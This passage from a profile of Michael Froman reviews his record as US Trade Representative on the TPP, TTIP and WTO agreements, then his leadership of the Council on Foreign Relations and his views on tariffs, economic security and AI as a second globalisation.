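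The official estimate is probably the best guide to the long run. But the USITC acknowledged that its model leaves out temporary unemployment and the cost of changing jobs, which were what many opponents worried about. The gain it forecast was also very small, at 0.15 percent of GDP, which an economy growing at 2 percent a year adds in about a month. Froman and Obama increasingly relied on the strategic argument that China would write Asia's trade rules if the United States did not.

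### The other objections

The complaint about secrecy became somewhat weaker in November 2015, when the governments published the full text three months before signing it. The 2015 law required them to wait at least 60 days between publication and signing. But once the text was published, the public could only accept or reject the agreement, and Warren had wanted people to have a say while it could still change.

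Critics also attacked investor–state arbitration, fearing that companies would use it to challenge health or environmental laws. In 2013 Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked Froman why an agreement with Europe would need private tribunals when European courts already protect property. Froman replied that he had no position yet, but promised that no trade agreement would weaken American financial regulation. USTR later stressed that the United States had never lost an arbitration case and that the TPP protected a government's right to regulate. The claim about the American record was true, but it did little to reassure smaller countries. In January 2016 the pipeline company TransCanada announced a $15 billion claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement over Obama's rejection of the Keystone XL oil pipeline. It dropped the claim after Trump reversed the decision.

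On labour, Froman told Benjamin Cardin of Maryland in 2013 that he wanted high standards in trade agreements, along with separate talks on human rights. He got a substantial concession from Vietnam, which agreed to allow unions independent of the Communist Party. American unions still opposed the TPP because they doubted that anyone would enforce it. A case against Guatemala under an older agreement supports their doubts. Froman revived it in 2014, and the United States lost in 2017, largely because it could not show that Guatemala's failures to enforce its labour laws had affected trade. The TPP required much the same proof.

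Froman also called the TPP's environmental rules the strongest in any trade agreement. They restricted subsidies for fishing depleted stocks and required action against wildlife smuggling, but the chapter did not mention climate change by name. Friends of the Earth accused him of putting Wall Street and corporate boardrooms ahead of the climate. Such groups already had some reason to distrust him. In 2013, when a Republican congressman complained about a European plan to rate fuel from tar sands as more polluting than ordinary oil, Froman answered "I share your concerns" and described how he had pressed the European Commission to consider the views of American refiners.

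Some Republicans cared more about currencies. Rob Portman of Ohio, a former US Trade Representative, told Froman in 2013 that a weaker yen gave Japanese cars a price advantage of about $6,000. Froman pointed to separate talks with Japan on cars, and told Brown that the Treasury was in charge of exchange rates. The twelve governments signed a side declaration against manipulating currencies, but they could not enforce it through trade sanctions. Portman announced in February 2016 that he opposed the TPP.

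### Why Congress never voted

The twelve countries signed the TPP in Auckland on 4 February 2016. The trade law gave the USITC 105 days after signing to report on the agreement, so a vote before late May was unlikely, and by then the presidential campaign was well under way. Donald Trump and Sanders attacked the agreement. Hillary Clinton, who had praised it as secretary of state, had opposed it since October 2015. McConnell, now majority leader, said the Senate would not take it up before the election, and Hatch still wanted a better result on biologics.

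Froman hoped for a vote between the election and the inauguration, and kept negotiating with Republicans about how other countries would carry out the agreement. Trump's victory ended that plan, and within days congressional leaders said there would be no vote.

When Froman was confirmed, USTR was aiming to finish the TPP by the end of 2013. It took almost two years longer, which hurt the agreement's chances by pushing the vote in Congress into an election year. Obama and Senate Democrats share the blame for the delay, since trade promotion authority came so late. An earlier vote might still have failed. The House had passed the authority by only ten votes, before members knew what the agreement contained.

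### Europe, Geneva and China

Froman's other large negotiation, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) with the European Union, did not get as far. Talks began in July 2013, and the two sides held fifteen rounds without reaching an agreement. Tariffs between them were already low, so most of the gains would have come from accepting each other's regulations. Many Europeans saw this as a threat to their food standards, and large crowds in Germany demonstrated against investor arbitration. The EU also sought more access to American public contracts and wanted the talks to cover financial regulation, which Froman had ruled out from the start. Germany's economy minister said in August 2016 that the talks had in effect failed. The EU formally declared its negotiating mandate obsolete in 2019.

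He had more success at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Before its December 2013 meeting in Bali, Froman told senators that the United States would accept a package only if it included a binding agreement on customs procedures. Ministers adopted one, the first agreement among all members since the WTO opened in 1995. It commits governments to publish their customs rules, accept documents before goods arrive and release shipments faster. India held it up in 2014 to get assurances about its public food stocks, and Froman helped negotiate the compromise that November. The agreement took effect in February 2017.

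More than fifty WTO members also agreed in December 2015 to remove tariffs on 201 information technology products, including new kinds of semiconductors and medical scanners. Trade in these products was worth about $1.3 trillion a year. The talks had stalled over China's long list of exceptions until Obama and Xi Jinping announced a compromise in November 2014. But separate talks on services and environmental goods stopped in 2016 without agreement. In May 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of a judge on the WTO's appeals body. The Trump administration later blocked every appointment, and since December 2019 the body has not had enough judges to hear cases.

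Froman told the Senate that the administration had brought 18 enforcement actions by June 2013. By January 2017 it had filed about 25 complaints at the WTO, 16 of them against China. When he was confirmed, cases over Chinese duties on American chickens and cars were still undecided, and the United States won both. It also won a case, filed before his term, against Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China lifted the limits in 2015, which helped American buyers but left them dependent on Chinese supplies. Wyden had asked Froman to pursue a settlement with China over solar panels, but the two countries never reached one.

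Froman also led talks on a bilateral investment treaty with China, which had begun in 2008. In 2013 China agreed to open all sectors to American investors except those on a list, a real change from its practice of approving foreign investments case by case. The two governments spent more than three years arguing over how long the list should be. Froman later called the treaty "more than 90 percent complete", but the remaining disagreements were about which industries China would open, so the figure was a poor measure of how close they were to a deal. The treaty would also have needed 67 votes in the Senate. The Trump administration stopped the talks.

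### After the withdrawal

Trump withdrew the United States from the TPP on 23 January 2017, three days after Froman left office. Japan and Australia led the effort to save it, and the remaining eleven countries signed a revised version, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, in March 2018. They kept the tariff cuts and most of the rules but suspended 22 provisions, including the biologics clause, most of which the United States had wanted. The pact took effect that December, and Britain joined in December 2024, so in 2026 it again has twelve members. China applied to join in 2021, which complicates the argument that the TPP would keep Beijing from writing the rules.

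American exporters recovered some of what they had lost. In a smaller agreement with Trump in 2019, Japan gave American beef the same tariff cut, to 9 percent. Trump's replacement for the North American Free Trade Agreement also borrowed heavily from the TPP, especially on digital trade and state-owned companies. It originally gave biologics ten years of protection, more than Froman had obtained, but House Democrats refused to approve the agreement until that clause was removed.

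The two WTO agreements are still in force, although American tariffs since 2018 have raised the cost of many Chinese electronics that the technology agreement covers. Froman hoped for free trade with 65 percent of the world economy, but that depended on the TPP and TTIP, and the United States is in neither.

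## What has he done since leaving government, and what does he argue?

### Mastercard and Disney

After leaving office in January 2017, Froman returned to CFR as a distinguished fellow. In 2018 he joined Mastercard as vice chairman and president for strategic growth. Ajay Banga, then its chief executive, had worked at Citigroup at the same time as Froman. Froman's job was to develop new lines of business and form partnerships, including with governments.

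He also led the company's work on financial inclusion, which means giving people outside the banking system access to digital payments. According to Princeton SPIA, Mastercard committed roughly $100 million a year to financial security programmes and to using data science for social purposes. The school credited his team with giving access to hundreds of millions of people and tens of millions of businesses run by women, though those totals don't show how much anyone used it. The programme also suited Mastercard, which earns fees on electronic payments but not on cash.

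Froman also joined Disney's board in 2018, and kept the seat when he moved to CFR. In 2024 the investor Nelson Peltz, who blamed the board for Disney's weak share price, tried to replace Froman and one other director with himself and an ally. Shareholders re-elected the existing board that April.

### A new president for CFR

Richard Haass, who had led CFR since 2003, announced in 2022 that he would step down. The board looked for a successor who knew international relations, had run organisations, had held senior government posts and was used to dealing with the public and the press. It approved Froman unanimously and announced him as CFR's fifteenth president on 1 March 2023. He met most of these criteria very well, but his ability to win over the public was less obvious, since he had argued for the TPP for more than three years without much success.

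Froman promised to bring in experts with a wider range of views, to reach more people outside the usual foreign policy circles, and to do more on climate and technology. He later told Time that he had launched four initiatives, in which CFR's fellows work on a shared problem. One is about American economic leadership, including trade and development, and another about what China is doing and how to respond. In a third, "climate realism", fellows look for technology and finance to limit warming even if the world passes 1.5 degrees Celsius. The last deals with AI, quantum computing, synthetic biology and other new technologies.

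CFR also set up a task force on economic security, which published its report in November 2025. Its cochairs were Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's commerce secretary; Justin Muzinich, a deputy Treasury secretary in Trump's first term; and James Taiclet, the chief executive of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

The most ambitious project so far is the Future of American Strategy initiative, which began in May 2026 and will run for several years under Rebecca Lissner, a former adviser to Kamala Harris. Twenty-seven fellows wrote articles for the launch, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 Annual Report* (2026), and the speakers included a Democratic and a Republican senator. The Council's page *The Future of American Strategy* includes the proposals for the Western Hemisphere that the initiative published in October, one of which is on critical minerals.

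Froman has made some progress in reaching a wider public. In July 2025, CFR brought local and state officials from 23 states to New York for three days of discussions (Council on Foreign Relations, *CFR in 2026*, 2026). CFR fellows also interviewed voters in Arizona and Wisconsin before the 2026 midterm elections. The interviews are the more interesting effort, because officials who accept an invitation from CFR are probably not its harshest critics.

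Froman writes a column, *The World This Week*, most Fridays. He published 24 of them between mid-December 2025 and early June 2026, nine with Iran or the Strait of Hormuz in the title. He regularly writes about trade and has written more about AI since the summer.

### How independent is CFR?

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) bases its claim to independence on the fact that it takes no money from governments, takes none from companies for research, and "takes no institutional positions on matters of policy", as one of its vice presidents said when introducing its webinar *Global Rules and Risks Shaping AI Policy* (2026). A CFR paper is therefore the view of whoever wrote it.

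Refusing government money is a real restriction, since competitors such as the Atlantic Council accept donations from foreign governments. The rule on corporate money is narrower than it sounds, because companies can still join CFR and pay annual dues. If those dues cover the cost of meetings, CFR can spend more of its other income on research.

The rule also leaves out the people who run or own companies. In the 2026 fiscal year, gifts to CFR's Annual Fund came to $12.4 million, or 12 percent of the operating budget, which implies a budget of about $103 million. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, Laurence Fink of the asset manager BlackRock, and David Rubenstein, CFR's chairman and a co-founder of the private equity firm Carlyle, each gave between $100,000 and $249,999, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *2025–26 Donor Listing* (2026). Robert Rubin gave between $50,000 and $99,999.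 Froman, Banga and Sanford Weill, a former chairman of Citigroup, each gave between $25,000 and $49,999.

None of these gifts seems likely to give its donor much influence. Even $249,999 is only about a quarter of one percent of the budget, and CFR decides how to spend the Annual Fund. CFR also accepts restricted gifts, which are more sensitive because the donor chooses the project. In 2026, it thanked donors for restricted gifts to its think tank and the Future of American Strategy initiative.

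The economic security task force is a more awkward case. Taiclet sits on CFR's board and gave between $25,000 and $49,999 of his own money. His company, Lockheed Martin, builds fighter jets and missiles, so he knows how easily a shortage of one mineral can stop a production line, and there is good reason to involve him. But Lockheed also stands to gain if the government pays to make those supplies safer, a conflict of interest that could exist even if CFR followed all its rules.

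The best-known dispute over CFR's money came in 2019, under Haass. More than fifty scholars, former officials and anti-corruption campaigners objected to a $12 million gift for internships from Len Blavatnik, a Soviet-born billionaire who made much of his fortune in Russian oil and aluminium. They argued that he was using American institutions to improve his reputation. Blavatnik, an American and British citizen, denied having ties to the Kremlin, and CFR kept the money. His family foundation appears on the 2025–26 list in the $50,000 to $99,999 range.

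CFR publishes people who disagree about tariffs, Ukraine and most other policies, but it is less neutral about whether the United States should lead at all. Froman told Time that CFR was founded partly to push back against isolationism and that "the importance of U.S. leadership remains". When he was appointed, he wanted to strengthen public support for that leadership. Many people share this view, but many of Trump's supporters reject it and could reasonably see it as CFR's institutional position.

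### "Polyamory"

Froman calls the present international order "polyamory" because governments now choose different partners for different purposes. His example is India, which wants technology and civil nuclear cooperation from the United States, weapons from Russia and oil from Iran. He told Time that countries knew which side they were on in the Cold War, and that liberal democracy had no serious rival for about thirty years afterwards. He prefers "polyamory" to the common term "multipolar", which he thinks suggests three or four groups of countries that do everything together.

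So Washington can seldom tell another country that it is either with the United States or against it. Froman concludes that the United States needs more diplomacy and has to offer something, since China already offers trade agreements, loans and infrastructure. He made much the same case for the TPP.

The Indian example partly undermines his argument. India stopped importing Iranian oil in 2019, after the first Trump administration threatened buyers with sanctions, so Washington could still force a choice when it cared enough. India was also already dealing with rival powers in the 1960s, when it bought Soviet fighter jets while depending on American food aid. The biggest change is that China is now rich enough to give many more countries a serious alternative.

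In *Trading Places* (2026), Froman writes that Europe and the United States had swapped positions on Russia and China by October 2026. For years, Europe had resisted American pressure to be tougher on both countries. Now European leaders were warning Trump about Vladimir Putin, and the French president and German chancellor had proposed a power to cut China off from the European market immediately if it used its control of rare earths as a weapon. Trump, meanwhile, was trying to stabilise relations with Beijing.

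### What economic security costs

Economic security means not depending on rivals for essential goods and technologies. Froman treats it as risk management. A stockpile of magnets or a second supplier works like insurance, and consumers or taxpayers pay the premium, so a government needs to decide which risks are worth insuring against.

In *In These Midterms, Foreign Policy Mattered* (2026), Froman proposed lower tariffs on goods of no strategic importance, such as trainers, T-shirts and cabinets. He also asked why the United States should not rely on Canada for aluminium, which is strategically important but comes from an ally. The principle is sensible but harder to apply than his examples suggest, because almost any industry can claim to be strategic. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration cited national security when it put tariffs on imported kitchen cabinets.

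Froman accepts that tariffs gave Washington leverage in the short term, but he thinks it is uncertain how much harm they will do later. They worked best on countries that were already friendly. Japan and the European Union agreed in 2025 to tariffs of 15 percent on most of their exports and promised large investments in the United States. But when Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to as much as 145 percent in the first half of 2025, Beijing threatened to withhold magnets and critical minerals. The United States then delayed an arms sale to Taiwan, let China buy more advanced chips and lowered some tariffs.

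Froman nevertheless considers China's economic model a danger to everyone, including China, an argument he set out in an August 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. China produces far more than its own people buy and exports the rest. Cheap Chinese goods close factories in the countries that import them, and voters there demand protection. If those countries then shut out Chinese goods, Chinese consumers will not be able to make up for the lost sales, and the resulting crisis could spread well beyond China.

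Germany is his main evidence. He wrote in October that it is losing 10,000 manufacturing jobs a month to Chinese imports, and Volkswagen plans to cut 50,000 jobs and close four plants. Chinese competition is clearly a large part of this, but German industry also lost its cheap Russian gas after 2022, so imports probably don't explain all the losses.

### Judging Trump's tariffs by Trump's aims

Froman often grants that Trump has identified a real problem and then questions the remedy. He told Time that Arctic security and China's role in Latin America deserved attention, whatever one thought of Trump's threats over Greenland and the Panama Canal. He took the same approach to trade in *Evaluating Trump’s Trade Policy on Trump’s Criteria*, published in May 2026. Jamieson Greer, Trump's trade representative, had named three measures of success: a smaller trade deficit, a larger share of manufacturing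 in the economy and higher wages for American workers.

Froman found mixed results. The goods deficit had fallen modestly, even allowing for the rush of imports before the tariffs began, and he thought tariffs had probably helped. Manufacturing had fallen from 9.8 percent of GDP in 2024 to 9.4 percent in 2025, though he noted that companies need years to plan and build factories. Hourly pay for ordinary factory workers had risen by about 5.4 percent during Trump's second term, but by only 1.2 percent after inflation. Greer had claimed a real gain of more than $1,000 per worker, but on Froman's figures it would be closer to $750 a year for someone working forty hours a week.

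The two men also disagreed on stage about whether factory jobs are better than service jobs. Greer said factory jobs pay more on average. Froman cited a 2024 Federal Reserve paper that found the extra pay for factory work had disappeared among workers of similar age, education and time in the job. He added that service workers below supervisor level earned $31.93 an hour in April 2026, against $30.10 in manufacturing. Factory workers still took home nearly 20 percent more a week because they worked longer hours.

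The Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that lobbies for domestic producers and supports tariffs, replied with an article headed "Mike Froman Is Wrong Again". The group pointed out that "services" includes software and finance, and that a restaurant or hotel job does less to support a family or a town. Froman conceded that this might have merit, since factory jobs tend to last longer, come with better benefits and are open to people without a degree. The objection weakens his hourly comparison, which doesn't account for education, but it has less force against the Federal Reserve paper, which does account for it.

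Froman was harsher in *Trump's New Tariffs* (July 2026). The Supreme Court had struck down Trump's global emergency tariffs in February, and the administration was replacing them under other laws. In one investigation, it accused sixty trading partners of failing to block goods made with forced labour. In another, it accused sixteen of building more industrial capacity than they needed. Froman thought the second charge was fair when applied to China but asked whether a trade surplus alone proves anything about the others.

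By then he was also measuring manufacturing over a longer period. It fell from 10.7 percent of GDP in early 2017, before Trump's first tariffs, to 9.4 percent in 2026. Factory employment had barely changed since January 2025, and spending on factory construction had fallen 22 percent in a year, partly because tariffs had made building materials more expensive. He summed up the political problem as "pay now, benefit (hopefully) later".

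These figures show that tariffs have not yet revived manufacturing, but not what would have happened without them. Manufacturing's share of the economy had been shrinking for decades before 2017. Judging Trump by the construction figure is also a little unfair, because Biden's subsidies for chips and batteries had pushed factory building to a record in 2024, and some decline was likely as those projects finished.

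After the Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, Froman wrote that voters had blamed the Iran war and tariffs for high prices. His evidence that voters were worried about prices is stronger than his evidence that they blamed tariffs. In a CFR poll that summer, 75 percent of Americans worried about affording food, but only 41 percent thought tariffs were raising prices. Vice President JD Vance blamed the defeat on the war. Froman wrote that tariffs "are easier to put on than they are to take off", and he did not expect Congress to remove them, because Trump could veto a bill unless Democrats attached it to legislation he had to sign.

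### AI as a second globalisation

Froman has called AI a "very high" priority for CFR because it affects economic security, technological leadership and national security. His fullest account of it is *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again*, a column published on 18 September 2026. He wrote it shortly after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to slow frontier development and politicians from Trump to Bernie Sanders responded. Froman thought the technology was revolutionary but the argument about it was very familiar.

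He began with jobs. Supporters of free trade promised that it would make the country richer overall, but this did not persuade people who saw local jobs move abroad. Some supporters of AI promise an economy so productive that people hardly need to work. Froman doubts that many people want this, because work gives them purpose as well as an income. He acknowledged that some of the feared job losses had yet to appear.

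The gains from AI may also be uneven. Globalisation made food, phones and much else cheaper for all Americans, but few of them noticed, and they saw large companies and investors doing far better than they were. Froman expects AI to be worse in this respect. Investors are putting trillions of dollars into the industry, and a few people are becoming extremely rich years before most of the public sees any benefit. He warned that even if AI eventually makes the whole country more prosperous, it may lose public support before then.

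Froman emphasises how people perceived globalisation, which makes the opposition to it sound more like a failure of communication than it was. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the American communities most exposed to Chinese imports still had fewer people in work more than a decade later. Cheaper phones did not make up for that. If the comparison with AI holds, explaining the benefits better will not be enough, and governments will have to do more for the people who lose out.

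His point about control is more original. Global supply chains moved decisions from familiar local businesses to distant strangers, and the backlash against globalisation was partly a wish to take back control. With AI, Froman argued, people are handing decisions to systems whose reasoning nobody fully understands. A worker whose factory moved to Mexico could at least find out which executive made the decision and why.

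Finally, Froman compared the sense that neither globalisation nor AI could be stopped. He attributes globalisation more to the shipping container and broadband than to any trade policy, and thinks the economic rewards of AI and the prospect of systems that improve themselves are driving AI forward in a similar way. This account is convenient for a former trade negotiator because it plays down the role of trade policy. Containers were in wide use by the 1970s, but American imports from China grew fastest after 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization and American companies no longer had to fear a sudden return of high tariffs. Governments had more choice over globalisation than he allows, and they probably have more over AI too.

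In June 2026 the US government used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models. The company withdrew the models from everyone because it could not separate users by nationality quickly enough. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (2026), Froman called American regulation "wholly inadequate". He argued that without a federal law on AI, officials have to stretch powers meant for other purposes, and companies cannot predict when they will. He considered it settled that the government, not the companies, would decide which models are too dangerous. He did not say what a law should contain, and he treated a proposed treaty banning superintelligence mostly as a joke.

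Froman argues that other countries now know Washington can cut off their access to the best American AI models, much as China can cut off their supply of magnets. This gives them an economic security reason to distrust the United States as a supplier. They can accept the risk or use weaker models of their own or open ones, which mostly come from China. Froman expects some to choose "AI sovereignty over serfdom", which would defeat the American aim of having allies build on American technology.

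The Chinese alternative improved within weeks. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. Chris McGuire, a CFR fellow whom Froman interviewed for *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), thought it was probably the best open model in the world.
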